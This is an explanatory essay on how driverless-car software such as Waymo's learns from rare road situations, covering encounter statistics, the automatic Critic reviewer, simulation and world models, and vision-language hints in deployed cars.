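The case against learning from data often rests on a comparison of experience. Suppose a situation comes up once in every 10 million miles. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 780,000 miles, and so can expect 0.078 encounters. If the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − *e*^(−0.078) ≈ 7.5%.

A fleet that has driven 100 million miles can expect ten encounters. Its chance of having had none is about one in 22,000.

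| The situation occurs once in | Chance that a person ever meets it | Encounters expected by a fleet with 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | Over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 million miles | 54% | 100 |
| 10 million miles | 7.5% | 10 |
| 100 million miles | 0.8% | 1 |

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver, the equivalent of almost 350 driving lifetimes. Over that distance, a situation that arises once every 10 million miles would come up about 27 times. Most people who meet such a situation have never seen it before, and many seem to cope. If a fleet still gets it wrong after 27 encounters, it appears to learn far less from each one than a person would.

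The comparison's arithmetic is sound, but most of the failures involve situations that are far more common than that. Matthew Raifman, the Berkeley researcher, said that some of these events are "edge cases for autonomous vehicles, but not necessarily edge cases for transportation". Someone who meets one stopped school bus a week for 36 school weeks a year would meet about 2,200 in 60 years. Waymo's cars have "thousands" of school bus encounters every week, so the fleet may get a human lifetime's worth in a week or so. A shortage of encounters therefore can't explain why the fleet had trouble with school buses.

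### What the comparison leaves out

The software can learn from an encounter only if the company notices that the car drove badly. Waymo relies largely on the Critic, an automatic reviewer, to find these cases. The Critic may not flag a car that slips between two cones and drives smoothly along an empty closed lane. If it misses nine of ten encounters, the software can learn from only one, and any failure to improve is due as much to the missed cases as to how the software learns.

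People also bring years of other experience to their first drive. By 17, a new driver has been awake for roughly 90,000 hours, and has waded through water, stood in crowds, waited for a teacher's permission and learned to back away from a lit firework. This experience is not included in mileage figures. When a man lit a firework in front of a Waymo on 4 July, the traffic situation would have been new to most drivers, but they would already have been familiar with fireworks.

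This objection was stronger when robotaxis learned almost entirely from driving. Waymo trained one of its networks using Gemini, which brings in knowledge from a vast amount of text and images unrelated to roads, so training only on traffic no longer explains the cars' failures. The cars may still lack what people learn by acting in the world and feeling the result, such as how hard moving water pushes.

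People don't always cope with these situations either. Five human drivers passed the same stopped bus as the Waymo on 12 January, and the Atlanta storm submerged human-driven cars too. Wendy Ju, who studies how people interact with robots at Cornell Tech, told The Verge that Waymos have trouble around school buses "because every driver has issues around school buses". She said drivers there have to make judgment calls between different things they are supposed to do.

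Still, people and software can make the same mistake for different reasons. Many drivers who pass a stopped school bus know what the stop arm means but are in a hurry, so their mistake doesn't show that they learn badly. The reason doesn't change the danger to a child crossing the road, but a claim about the limits of learning depends mostly on it.

Some of the failures also came from decisions that people had written into the software, so they can't be used to judge how well a neural network learns. Cruise's engineers chose to make a car pull over after a side impact, and Waymo's engineers chose to have cars request guidance about dark traffic lights.

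Failures that involve wrong priorities are harder to classify. The design site Yanko Design said the San Antonio car "saw the hazard clearly" and still chose the wrong response. If that were the full explanation, the software would already have learned enough about the water, and engineers would only have to change how it ranks its priorities. But the software may also have underestimated the danger, and its estimate probably came from training.

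Waymo's first school bus fix and its June fix for closed lanes both changed the software's priorities. If priorities had been the only problem, both fixes should have ended the violations. The violations that followed are therefore better evidence than the original ones of a weakness in what the software had learned to recognise. Even so, they are evidence about particular systems at a particular time, and do not show that a system trained on data could never do better.

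### Practising in invented worlds

Developers rely mainly on simulation to prepare their software for rare events. Waymo's software has driven tens of billions of miles in simulation. The simplest method replays a recording, but the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. In closed-loop simulation, the other vehicles react to what the car does. If a simulated robotaxi tried to overtake a police traffic break, for instance, the patrol cars could move across to block it, as the real ones did in San Francisco.

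Until recently, the industry took all its training data from real cars in real situations, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026). In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which it built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates simulated environments. The model can produce scenes that the cars rarely or never encounter, such as snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026) also mentions tornadoes and wandering elephants.

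These examples are impressive but oddly chosen, given that Waymo's cars have since had trouble with school buses, cones, crowds and puddles. Engineers have to think of a situation before they can simulate it. They may think of an elephant, but they are less likely to think of a lorry that hides a traffic officer for three seconds until a car has failed in that situation.

Cummings objects to using simulated data to build and check these models. She calls it "the ultimate in hubris" and predicts that it will cause deaths. Koopman worries that the result is AI talking to AI, with no reliable link to the real world. Waymo's own design gives his worry a concrete basis, because the company explained in December 2025 that its driving software, its simulator and its Critic all derive from the same foundation model. If that model doesn't represent a row of widely spaced cones as a closure, the simulated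 traffic may ignore the closure, the car may drive through it and the Critic may find nothing wrong.

Waymo has some protection against this. It feeds events from real driving back into training, and its engineers can check simulated objects and road layouts separately from the images. The company also cites its low crash rate as evidence that the method works, but that is weak evidence of how well the cars handle closed lanes and emergency scenes.

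Waabi, a Canadian developer of driverless trucks and robotaxis, runs paired tests that compare how its software drives in simulation and in the real world, and its founder, Raquel Urtasun, reports a "realism score" of 99.7%. Waymo told Axios that its own model reaches the highest level of realism to date on internal benchmarks, but gave no score.

Waabi's figure measures how well the simulator matches reality, not how well the software drives. If the car made the same mistake in both, the simulator would still score perfectly. A high average can also hide rare errors. Suppose the score were the share of driving in which the simulated and real versions agree, and unusual scenes made up a thousandth of that driving. A simulator that got all of those scenes wrong could still score 99.9%. The comparison also requires a matching real-world drive, which is difficult to arrange for events such as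 tornadoes.

### Language-and-vision models in deployed cars

Waymo also hopes to handle unfamiliar situations with a vision-language model that it trained using Gemini. Besides the burning vehicle in the road, the company gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash, where the car has to interpret the gestures in context. It claims that the model helps with situations "far outside its standard training data". Neither its December 2025 post nor its August 2026 post gives a score on such scenes or an error rate, so the examples only illustrate the model's purpose.

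According to *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), slides by the head of the company's machine-learning platform, the model takes text prompts along with sensor data. It sends hints to the driving software and can also output scene descriptions, rationales and other text.

Waymo says a language-and-vision model helps drive its deployed fleet but doesn't drive the cars by itself. The company has not disclosed how much of the large model's knowledge the smaller version in the cars retains, or how often a hint changes what a car does.

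This leaves several ways for the system to fail even if the large model interprets a scene perfectly. In the San Francisco traffic break, the smaller model in the car may not have recognised the roadblock, or may have recognised it too late for a car at freeway speed. Or it may have sent the right hint in time, but the decoder gave more weight to the open road ahead. The first would be an interpretation failure and the last a priority failure, and adding general knowledge would fix only the first.

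If Waymo stores the rationales, they could help investigators here. A rationale saying that the police were holding back traffic would show that some part of the system had recognized the situation. It wouldn't prove that this recognition affected the steering, because a model can produce a sensible explanation that played no part in the decision.

Waymo could test the influence of the hints by running the same rare scenes with and without them. To find out whether the software can generalise, Waymo would also have to leave a whole type of situation, such as moving roadblocks, out of training and then test the cars on it. Human volunteers who had never met a moving roadblock could drive the same scenes in a simulator, which would provide a measured failure rate to replace the claim about what "any human driver" would do.

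Bryant Walker Smith has asked for something similar after real incidents. Smith wants Waymo to explain what happened and why, including what it doesn't yet know, and how it will prevent both the same failure and "otherwise analogous incidents". If a car has lost track of a police officer hidden from view, analogous incidents might include losing track of a child who runs behind a parked van or a road worker who steps behind a lorry.
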